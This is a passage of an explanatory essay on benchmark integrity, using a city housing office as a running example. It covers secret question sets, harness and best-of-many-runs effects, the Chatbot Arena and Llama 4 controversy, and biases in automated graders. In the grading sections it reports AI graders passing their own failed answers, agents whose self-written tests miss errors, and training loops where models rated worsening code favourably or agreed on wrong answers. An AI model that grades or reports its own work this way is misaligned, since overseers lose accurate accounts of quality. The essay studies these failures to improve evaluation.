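In Tier 4, the models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen, so there's no sign that access helped. In Tiers 1–3, they did better on the problems OpenAI had access to, though Epoch reports that the difference isn't statistically significant. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because there are only 53 held-out problems. The standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so an advantage would have to be around 15 points before the test could reliably distinguish it from luck. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. If that explains the gap, a model from a company with no access should show the same gap, so it would help to know how a rival's model did on each group. The models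 tested are also later than o3, so their results can't show how o3 got its 25.2%.

OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which describes the version released in June 2026. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, Epoch instead offers the programs that check solutions to anyone who pays a fee and promises not to give any company exclusive access, according to the collection's *FrontierMath* page. A company and its competitors can therefore all use the programs to guide their research.

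FrontierMath had an outside author from the beginning, but the test was less independent than readers thought. The company with the most to gain from a high score owned the questions, could read most of the answers and controlled when the public found out about this arrangement.

### The trouble with secret questions

Keeping every question secret from developers has a drawback, because fewer people can check the questions for errors. The June 2026 version of FrontierMath corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems (42%) because of errors that had survived for up to a year and a half, even though experts had written and vetted the benchmark. Only a few people could look for these mistakes, and Epoch eventually used AI to help with the review. Public benchmarks contain plenty of mistakes too, but any reader can find and report them.

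If a test's author publishes the questions, developers can train on them, but if the author keeps them secret, outsiders can't check them. Secrecy also gives power to whichever organisation holds the questions, and it may have its own reasons to favour a particular developer.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* argues that companies such as Scale AI have a financial reason to choose questions that suit the developers who buy their training data. Even if such a company resists this incentive, it may hire the same people to write the training data and judge the test. Those people would tend to prefer models that had learned to answer the way they do.

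The post includes a simulation of two such companies, in which GPT-4o played the staff of Alpha and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the staff of Beta. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the experimenters trained one new model on Alpha's answers and another on Beta's. Both new models then answered 805 further questions, and for each question GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the answer they preferred. GPT-4o chose the Alpha model's answer 50.7% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the Beta model's answer 60.9% of the time.

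The ranking depended on who did the judging, even without any intent to cheat. The experiment can't show which judge was more accurate, since Beta's model may have been better. AI models are also known to favour text like their own, and human staff may do so less, so the experiment is a poor guide to how large the effect is at Scale or any other company.

One option is to keep the questions secret only until the test is over. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems in early October 2026. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. On 14 October the project published everything, including the problems, the human solutions and the referees' reports. Outsiders can now check the test, but the problems can't usefully be reused, so every round needs a new set. Ten problems also give only a very rough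 score.

Another way is to ask questions that nobody has answered. The benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom consists of 68 published problems that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so a proof checker grades the answers and there is no answer key to steal. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that parts of a solution may still be in the literature. The housing office can't use this approach, because no program can check whether advice about rent is good.

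### Keeping the developer guessing

Secret tests may also change what developers train for. Contamination concerns particular questions, but a developer who knows only what kinds of question a test contains can still train for those and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) treats this as a game between a developer and an evaluator.

Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list of test tasks can guarantee the best model for society if it leaves anything out. In their setup, the evaluator wants a model that does well on all the tasks people need, weighted by how often they need them, but it knows only some of those tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score the test, the developer builds its model, and then the evaluator runs the test. If the evaluator has announced a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training for that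 list.

If the evaluator draws one task at random from a secret pool, the developer does best by training for every task it thinks might be in the pool, in proportion to how likely it thinks each one is to be there. This can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. If the tenants' charity has no questions in Somali, but the developer believes it might, Somali-speaking residents still get a better system.

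The scheme works as well as the developer's guesses match what people need. Suppose that half of the residents' messages are about the rules, 30% leave out a vital fact and 20% are in other languages, while the developer expects a test with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The distance between the two, which is half the sum of the differences, is 0.1. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible model is at most

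4 × *B* × 0.1 = 0.4*B*,

where *B* is the largest gap that any two models could show on a single task. If that gap is 100 points, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 40. The actual loss could be far smaller, but the theorem is more useful for showing which way the incentive points than for predicting a result.

Over time the developer learns what the evaluator asks. If each round reveals *k* tasks and there are *N* tasks in the world, the upper bound on the loss after *t* rounds grows in proportion to *kt*/(*kt* + *N*). With 400 tasks and ten revealed each week, this fraction reaches a half after 40 weeks. Revealing one task a week would delay that to 400 weeks, but would make the weekly score about three times as noisy. The evaluator can avoid this tradeoff by finding out what its test leaves out, for instance from users' complaints, and adding it. In simulations based on an existing benchmark,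 the harm from leaks rose at first and then shrank when the evaluator did this, but kept growing when it never did. The worst policy was to reveal many tasks and update the test slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

Their developer is simulated, and a real one may guess badly or find out what is in the pool. The more awkward assumption is that the evaluator acts in society's interest. Critics of private data companies doubt this, and the random draw makes their doubts harder to settle because an outsider can't easily tell a random selection from a convenient one. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can reduce public accountability. The housing office could let a second organisation, with no link to any developer, inspect the charity's questions and watch the draw.

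### Choosing the test author

Who should write a test depends on what the test is for. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four arrangements, in which a government institute writes the test itself, hires experts to write it jointly, pays outsiders to write it independently, or leaves it to the AI companies. They recommend establishing who is able to write a given test before deciding who should.

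The first step rules out anyone without the necessary expertise, money, access to the model or permission to see secret information. The choice among those left depends on who would be quickest, whose interests fit the public's, and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work. Whether a company with a conflict of interest is a tolerable author may therefore depend on how readily others can verify its test.

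Two of their examples concern biological weapons. A test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for making advanced weapons may require classified information and deep access to the model, so they would have government institutes write it. A test of whether a model helps people use public information needs biologists, but probably no classified information and little special access. They would pay several outside groups to write this second test, and perhaps also require the companies to write tests that others can verify.

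Thurnherr and colleagues admit that their criteria can't settle every case, and they don't say how to weigh speed against independence when the two conflict. They also note that writing a test and running it can be hard to separate, because some test writers need to try out their methods on the model they will test. For example, a charity that tried its draft questions on the developer's system would be sending those questions to the developer.

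For the housing office, the criteria fairly clearly favour benefits advisers as the question writers. They know what residents ask and what a good reply contains, and they can write it down without classified information or special access. The developer has no comparable advantage. The office could pay the charity to write the questions, own them itself, and put in the contract that no developer may see them before the test.

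## Who runs the test and chooses which results to report

Whoever ran the test could change the score a lot without making a false statement, even if benefits advisers wrote 500 excellent questions and the housing office hid them from every developer until the day of the test.

### One model, three scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of puzzle games on a coloured grid. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves. It scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as a typical person playing for the first time.

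In the summer of 2026, testers published scores of 13.3%, 38.3% and 95.35% for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same public games. They had used different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, controls how much it can remember and gives it tools.

The 13.3% came from the foundation's standard harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning, summarized the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it, and got 38.3%.

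The highest score came from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They also reran every game that scored below 80, with the model set to reason for longer, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, but a reader who sees only "95%" won't know that low-scoring games were rerun.

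Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a later model at six reasoning settings. In the standard harness, the model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Testers had similar disputes before ARC-AGI-3. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter accepts that OpenAI's changes to the setup may have been justified, but thinks they made comparison with other systems meaningless.

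After the tests are run, someone chooses which results to publish. If two equally good models were tested on 20 benchmarks, each would come out ahead on about ten by luck alone, and each developer could advertise the ten it had won. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's launch charts for GPT-6.2 Astra as "somewhat selected", though readers could find the other results in the company's announcement. The settings chosen for a rival's model also affect the comparison. On one independent index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led at its highest reasoning setting, but at its next setting down it only tied with OpenAI's model.

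### The best of many tries

How far the best of several tries overstates a model's ability depends on the number of tries and on how much luck affects each score. Suppose a developer has *N* versions of a model, all equally good, and tests each of them once. Each score is the true ability plus an error. Assume that the errors are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. The chance that all *N* errors are below *zσ* is

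Φ(*z*)^*N*,

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that one of them is. Setting this to one half gives the median of the highest error, which is 1.50*σ* for ten versions and 1.95*σ* for 27. The average is slightly higher, because the highest error is occasionally very large:

| Versions tested | Expected error of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*σ* |
| 3 | 0.85*σ* |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* |
| 27 | 2.00*σ* |
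| 50 | 2.25*σ* |

A developer might test ten versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the housing office's 500 questions and publish only the best score. With a standard error of 1.8 points, that score would average about 82.8%. With 27 versions, it would average about 83.6%, and the usual 95% interval around 83.6% runs from 80.3% to 86.8%, which excludes the true accuracy of 80%.

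Two of the assumptions often fail. If every version answers the same 500 questions, an easy set raises all their scores, so their errors are not independent. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, and the best of ten scores is on average only about 1.9 points too high.

If the versions also differ in ability, the winner is probably both better and luckier than the others. If true abilities follow a normal distribution with the same spread as the errors, about half of the winner's lead over the average version comes from ability. Testing many versions is therefore a sensible way to choose a product, but the winner needs a second test on new questions to get an unbiased score.

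### Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the votes into scores so that model A's chance of beating model B is

1/(1 + 10^((*s*_B − *s*_A)/400)),

where *s*_A and *s*_B are their scores. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

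The public writes the questions and grades the answers, and the Arena's operators run the test. This arrangement separates developers from the testing and grading, but it left them in control of which versions of their models to enter and, in some cases, which scores to publish.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, whose disappointing scores a developer could keep private, they also collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, plus 16 more on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had tested ten on the main leaderboard, a small company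 called Reka had tested one, and academic laboratories had tested none.

Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They couldn't see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they tested the effect with Cohere's models. They entered the same model twice without telling the operators that the two entries were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

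The operator, now called Arena, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who picks the higher score is exploiting that noise. If the published margins of about 21 points are the usual 95% intervals, they imply a standard error of about 11. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about 22 points too high. A model with a 22-point lead would win only 53% of contests, but the lead could move it up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

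Arena's operators have a better case against the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and the gain is proportional to that spread. Arena's own estimate of the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Since the best of 50 scores is expected to be 2.25 standard errors too high, this implies a standard error of about 5 points, less than half the figure from Cohere's experiment. More votes per version would explain the difference.

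Arena also argues that the inflation fades as new visitors vote on the released model. Inflation caused by luck does fade, but slowly. If a version had 3,000 votes before the developer chose it and 2,000 afterwards, a score based on all 5,000 would keep roughly three-fifths of that inflation, while a score based only on the new votes would have none.

New votes don't remove an advantage gained by tailoring a model to the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena responds that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an automated grader,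 so the result doesn't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and the Arena's, but a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on Arena data.

Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Arena that was tuned to appeal to human voters and differed from the version it released for download. Buyers could not have learned how good the released version was from votes on the experimental one, however many there were. The case also appears to conflict with Arena's statement that it has always published results only for publicly available models.

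Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap private versions, for example at three at a time. Arena instead planned to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena would mark the score as "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

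The provisional label is useful but doesn't show how many versions the developer tested. With ten versions, one too few to trigger the label, the expected inflation is 1.54 standard errors, about three-quarters of the inflation with 27. Capping the number of versions at three would reduce the expected inflation to 0.85 standard errors, but if the cap applied only to simultaneous tests, a developer could get around it by testing one batch after another.

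The leaderboard began as a university project, but Contrary Research now profiles its operator as a company, under its earlier name, LMArena. A company has a stronger commercial reason than a university project to stay on good terms with the developers whose new models attract its visitors.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% and 70.3%

By November 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation was publishing two kinds of score for ARC-AGI-3. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", the harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer designed. The November and December results below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the GPT-6 Astra results come from ARC Prize.

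| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the same minimal software as its competitors and 100% with software that suits it. Both scores can be valid because they measure the model under different conditions. The 100% score is more useful to a customer who will use the model with OpenAI's own memory features. The 70.3% score is closer to what a customer would get from a contractor whose program keeps only short notes between steps.

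Comparing scores from different columns can be misleading. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness, even though Astra's adapted score of 100% is well above Fable's standard score of 81.2%. These figures don't include an adapted score for Fable, so they don't show which model would do better with its own developer's software.

The same mistake exaggerates progress over time. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the same semi-private games, so the new model seemed to have gained 92 points. But the 7.8% came from the standard harness, where the new model gained 55 points. That is still a very large improvement, and readers could have calculated it on launch day, when ARC Prize published both scores, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

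The foundation defends its standard harness as a fair comparison and argues that a truly general AI should succeed with it. OpenAI replies that it uses the other settings in its products, so tests should use them too. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its explanation is convincing, because a model that loses its plans after every move has a disadvantage it may never face when customers use it. A shared harness may also handicap some models more than others, much as HELM's single prompt format may have handicapped Anthropic's.

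### Testers in a hurry

OpenAI spotted the missing reasoning because it knew how its models normally work. An outsider with less knowledge or time may miss such a problem and report that a model can't do something it can. Evaluators call the work of getting a model to show its full ability *elicitation*.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, disclosed the limits of its testing of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it tested the model in a "relatively short time" and with only simple agent scaffolds, the software that lets a model act over many steps. METR expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores. It had reached a similar conclusion about an earlier model, o1-preview, which did no better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's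 abilities.

A warning that a score may be understated matters most when the test measures danger. An understated score may lead a customer to overlook a good product, but it may lead a government to allow a dangerous one. The developer's incentive also changes, because it wants a high score for usefulness but a low one for the ability to help with a cyberattack. A rushed outside test of that ability may therefore suit the developer.

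Even with a perfect harness, a few failures don't prove that a model is harmless. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task, it will fail ten independent attempts in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Someone who could make 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. To conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%, a tester needs about 59 attempts, all of them failures. That calculation accounts for chance but not for a badly chosen tool.

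Some outside testers now have results ready when a model comes out. ARC Prize published scores for GPT-6 Astra in 12 combinations of harness and reasoning setting on launch day, so it must have had access beforehand. But running a model on a fixed set of games takes a predictable amount of work, whereas the search for the best tools for an agent can continue for as long as the tester has new ideas. Embedded assessments, such as Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, might give outsiders more help from the developer's staff, but would not necessarily give them enough time.

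### Plans, complete records and fixed setups

Before the first run, the tester could register a plan that states the number of runs, the model version, the harness, the time limit and which result will be the main one. A third party would keep a dated copy. The plan might contain a mistake, such as a harness that throws away the model's reasoning, so the tester should be free to correct it and publish the results from before and after the correction, with an explanation.

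Registration works badly if the developer can run the test in private. The developer could try 27 versions, register a plan for the winner and run that version once more. Unless that run used new questions, its score would still reflect much of the luck that helped that version win. Registration therefore depends on someone else keeping the questions and counting the runs.

Disclosing every run also depends on someone outside the developer counting the runs. Arena's operators have a record of every version they test, so they could publish all the scores, or at least the number of versions and the average. A reader who knew that a score was the best of 27 with a standard error of 11 could subtract about 22 points to correct for this selection. That would be too much if the versions truly differed in ability, but it would be a better guess than subtracting nothing. However, publishing this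 information would reveal more about developers' unreleased products, and developers might test fewer of them in public.

Fixed setups remove more of the tester's choices. In the ARC Prize's 2026 competition, entrants' programs ran without internet access and within set limits on hardware and time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that had nine hours on a single processor for ARC-AGI-3 and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Frieder had to compress the underlying model heavily to stay within these limits. Such rules make comparisons between entries much fairer, but the results show what people can do on that hardware rather than what the strongest models can do.

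Faisal reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions to the competition, an average of nearly 12 each, so the best public scores were probably partly due to luck. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers based the final ranking on a private evaluation, so teams gained no advantage from picking a submission that happened to suit the public puzzles.

A housing office could copy the useful parts of this at a modest cost. Its contract could specify the version and settings that residents will use, and require that an outside tester run the 500 questions three times and that all three scores and their average be published. Developers could submit a second, labelled result with their preferred settings if they offer the city the same settings at the quoted price.

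## Who grades the answers

Running the housing office's 500 questions three times produces 1,500 answers, and somebody has to decide which are good. Evaluators mostly use one of four methods.

| Kind of grading | How it works | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A program compares the answer with an answer key | The key, and the program's ability to recognise a right answer in another form |
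| Program tests | The tester runs code that the system wrote and checks the output | The choice of test cases |
| Human judgement | A person compares the answer with a written rubric | The rubric, and the person's competence, care and honesty |
| Automated grader | An AI model compares the answer with a rubric | The rubric, the model, its instructions and whoever controls them |

Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* illustrates program tests with a function that finds the largest number that divides two others. Given 15 and 20, it should return 5. A function that returned 5 for every pair would also pass that test, so a reader of the results depends on whoever chose the test cases.

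Exact-match grading can go badly wrong, even though it seems to need the least trust. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks. In one problem, a model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), while the answer key had √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the grading program gave the model zero. On that benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the researchers changed the grading method and removed 13 flawed questions out of 100. Across the six benchmarks, the physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the questions or answer keys, 95 to the graders and only 19 to the model. For four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt, so they could find undeserved fails but not undeserved passes.

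Exact match and program tests don't suit the messages the housing office most needs to test. If a resident writes that her hours have been cut and her brother has moved in, a rubric might require the system to ask whether the brother pays rent, but someone still has to judge whether a reply asks this. As tests get closer to useful work, more of the result depends on such judgements.

At five minutes per answer, a benefits adviser would need 125 hours to grade 1,500 answers. An automated grader would be much cheaper, so the office will be tempted to use one, but readers would then have to take more on trust.

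### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators often defend a grader by reporting how often it agrees with another one. Suppose an adviser and an automated grader each pass 85% of the answers and agree on 90% of them. If they had passed answers at random at those rates, they would both have passed 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% and both failed 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they would have agreed 74.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement they achieved:

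κ = (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the graders had each passed only half of the answers, they would have agreed 50% of the time by chance, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Like the agreement rates between medical assessors, kappa can hide a bias towards one side. In the example, the two graders disagree on 50 of 500 answers, 25 in each direction. If the automated grader instead passed all 50, it would pass 85% of answers overall and the adviser would pass 75%. Kappa would rise to 0.69, even though the automated grader would score the product ten percentage points higher than the adviser. A report on a grader should therefore give both pass rates as well as kappa.

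People often disagree with one another too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two researchers each judged 400 pairs of AI answers, picking the better answer or calling a tie. They agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.48.

### Automated graders compared with people

According to Huyen, a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time, while humans agreed with one another 81%. That made automated grading look at least as good as human grading, but neither figure accounts for agreement by chance.

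In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) judged automated graders by comparing their scores with experts' scores. The material graded included school pupils' essays, written answers about biology, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and models' replies to harmful requests. The researchers tested five ways of instructing a grader on five models. Giving the model the rubric in a single prompt generally worked best.

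More elaborate methods could do much worse. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with the plain rubric, 44% after a model rewrote the rubric, and 47% after a program tuned the instructions. GPT-4.1 graded the same answers each time, so whoever writes the instructions has a lot of control over the grades.

RAND also ran a small pilot with non-expert graders. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with at most introductory college biology graded 48 biology answers. GPT-4.1's average error was 3 points lower than the assistants' on the essays and 1.5 points lower on biology, though only the essay difference was statistically significant. Dev and colleagues estimate that the automated grader cost less than a thousandth as much.

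This is decent evidence for using an automated grader in place of untrained people. We can learn little from it about replacing benefits advisers, because the experts' scores were treated as correct and no grader could have beaten them. The pilot also couldn't have detected favouritism towards a developer's own models, because the grader came from OpenAI, while pupils wrote the essays and a Mistral model wrote the biology answers.

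### Preference for familiar answers

Zheng and colleagues had found signs of such favouritism in 2023. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and an early Claude model gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But a model may rate its own answers higher because they are better, so later studies compare how different graders score the same answers.

Awuni and colleagues had four families of open-weight models grade one another in every combination, in 9,312 judgements. Models graded answers from their own family and from other families, but never their own. The researchers compared how same-family and other graders judged each family's answers, and found biases of 3.4 to 8.4 points towards a grader's own family. Qwen and Yi both showed a bias of 7.6 points. Without this comparison, Qwen appeared to favour its family by 16 points and Yi appeared unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better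 and Yi's were worse. These fairly old models were also poor graders in general, since swapping the order of two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Earlier research cited in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that graders also respond to an answer's length and emotional tone.

Newer models show the same preference. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The gap ranged from 0.32 places for the smallest Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

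Part of this gap arises because a grader that moves its own answer up the list pushes the other seven down. If all eight graders were equally biased, each would need to raise its own answer by only about 1.07 places to produce a gap of 1.22. The researchers had not finished collecting doctors' rankings, so they can't say which graders were closest to sound medical opinion.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a requirement, some graders were over 50% more likely to mark the requirement as met if the answer was their own. In a coding test, GPT-5 rarely made this mistake, and 97% of its verdicts were right, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. On HealthBench,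 OpenAI's medical benchmark, where many requirements are matters of opinion, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of graders did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Two Llama models showed the opposite bias and graded their own answers more harshly than those of other models.

One likely cause is familiarity. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, a grader predicted the words of an answer from its own family about twice as well as those of other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%.

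A developer's own model is a poor grader of the developer's products, even if everyone at the company is honest. The model's grading mistakes tend to favour the developer, which has a stake in the result and little reason to look for mistakes that raise its score.

Suppose products A and B both answer 80% of the office's questions well. The automated grader comes from A's developer and passes 95% of good answers from either product, but it also passes 45% of A's bad answers and only 30% of B's. The scores are then

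A: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 85%

B: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 82%.

A university with no ties to either company could write and run the whole test and still publish this false three-point lead. The arrangement is probably common in medicine, where a review cited by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues found that OpenAI's models are the most popular automated graders.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) compare companies that evaluate their own AI with companies that audit their own accounts. They work at Forum AI, which builds automated graders based on experts' judgements, so they have an interest in making this comparison. It is still a good comparison, and it applies to the choice of grading model as well as the choice of evaluator.

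### When the system knows more than its grader

An honest grader can still be less capable than the system it grades. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. They decided against an automated grader because it would have added another source of error. Instead, they turned questions about formulas into questions with numerical answers that a system couldn't easily guess.

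The specialists first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. When they rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle mistakes, and in each case the model had been right. Its final score was 49 out of 50. If the researchers had trusted an answer key with five mistakes, a perfect system would have scored 90%, while a system that made the same five mistakes and no others would have scored 100%.

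The researchers found these mistakes because the model disagreed with the answer key. They would have missed a mistake that both the model and a specialist made. Such shared mistakes are probably rare in long numerical answers, but they could easily occur in advice about rent, where an adviser and a system may both rely on an outdated rule. The office could ask its graders to cite the current regulation and send disputed answers to a second adviser.

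### Systems that write their own tests

AI agents that write software often test it themselves before handing it over. A pass may mean that the work is correct or that the agent has missed an error, as *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) points out.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines 249 engineering programs that agents submitted and that failed an outside benchmark. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the agent's own reference calculation shared a mistake or an unchecked assumption. In another case, the agent allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to calculate, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed. Because the study covers only failures, it doesn't show how often agents' tests mislead them overall.

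An agent can also write a correct program but test it poorly. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent correctly tied certain records to individual users but never tested that part of the program. When the researchers planted a fault there, the program still passed all the agent's tests, but an independent verifier caught the fault. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes agents that wrote checking programs with unjustified conditions, then tried them only on solutions that happened to meet those conditions, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

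The danger grows when a developer uses the grades to train the system, because the system then learns to produce whatever the grader rewards. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that take part in their own improvement. In one study it cites, a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In another, a model that wrote tasks and a model that solved them increasingly agreed on wrong answers. In both cases, a developer watching only the scores would have seen progress. The housing office should therefore ask which automated graders a developer used in training, and use a different one for its test.

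### Making the grades more trustworthy

Hiding the systems' names, which seems to help with human assessors in medicine, does little to stop automated graders from favouring their own answers. When Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the names visible, the average bias was 1.15 places, slightly lower than the 1.24 with names hidden. The graders were probably responding to style or ways of reasoning that remain without the names. Hiding names is still worth doing, since people may also read the answers.

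Using several graders from different developers works better. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families generally reduced self-preference, though it didn't eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as the individual graders. But a product still has an advantage if the panel includes a model from its own developer. In the medical rankings, GPT-5.6 Sol had an average place of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Each model's own vote made up an eighth of its average. Without those votes, the averages would be about 4.67 and 4.47, and Sonnet would be ahead. An evaluator should therefore leave out graders from any developer whose product is in the test.

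*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that a panel can't correct a bias that all its members share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long tended to rank 1.31 places higher. If every grader favours long answers, they may agree closely and still choose the wrong answer.

Experts can look for shared biases by regrading a random sample of answers, including both passes and fails, without seeing the automated grades. If they find that the automated grader passes a share *s* of good answers and a share *f* of bad ones, the evaluator can correct a reported pass rate *p*:

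true share of good answers = (*p* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

For product A this gives (0.85 − 0.45)/(0.95 − 0.45), or 80%, and for product B (0.82 − 0.30)/(0.95 − 0.30), also 80%. Product A's false lead disappears, but only because the experts regraded each product's answers separately.

The sample also has to be large. Among 100 of B's answers, only about 20 would be bad, so the estimate of *f* could easily be off by 20 percentage points. If the experts estimated it at 50% instead of 30%, the corrected score would fall from 80% to 71%. A hundred answers are enough to reveal a very bad grader, but the office would need many more to tell two similar products apart, and having experts grade them would use up much of the saving from automation. Experts may also disagree. Two who applied Goldfarb and colleagues' written standard for political neutrality had an agreement of 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha,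 which, like kappa, allows for chance.

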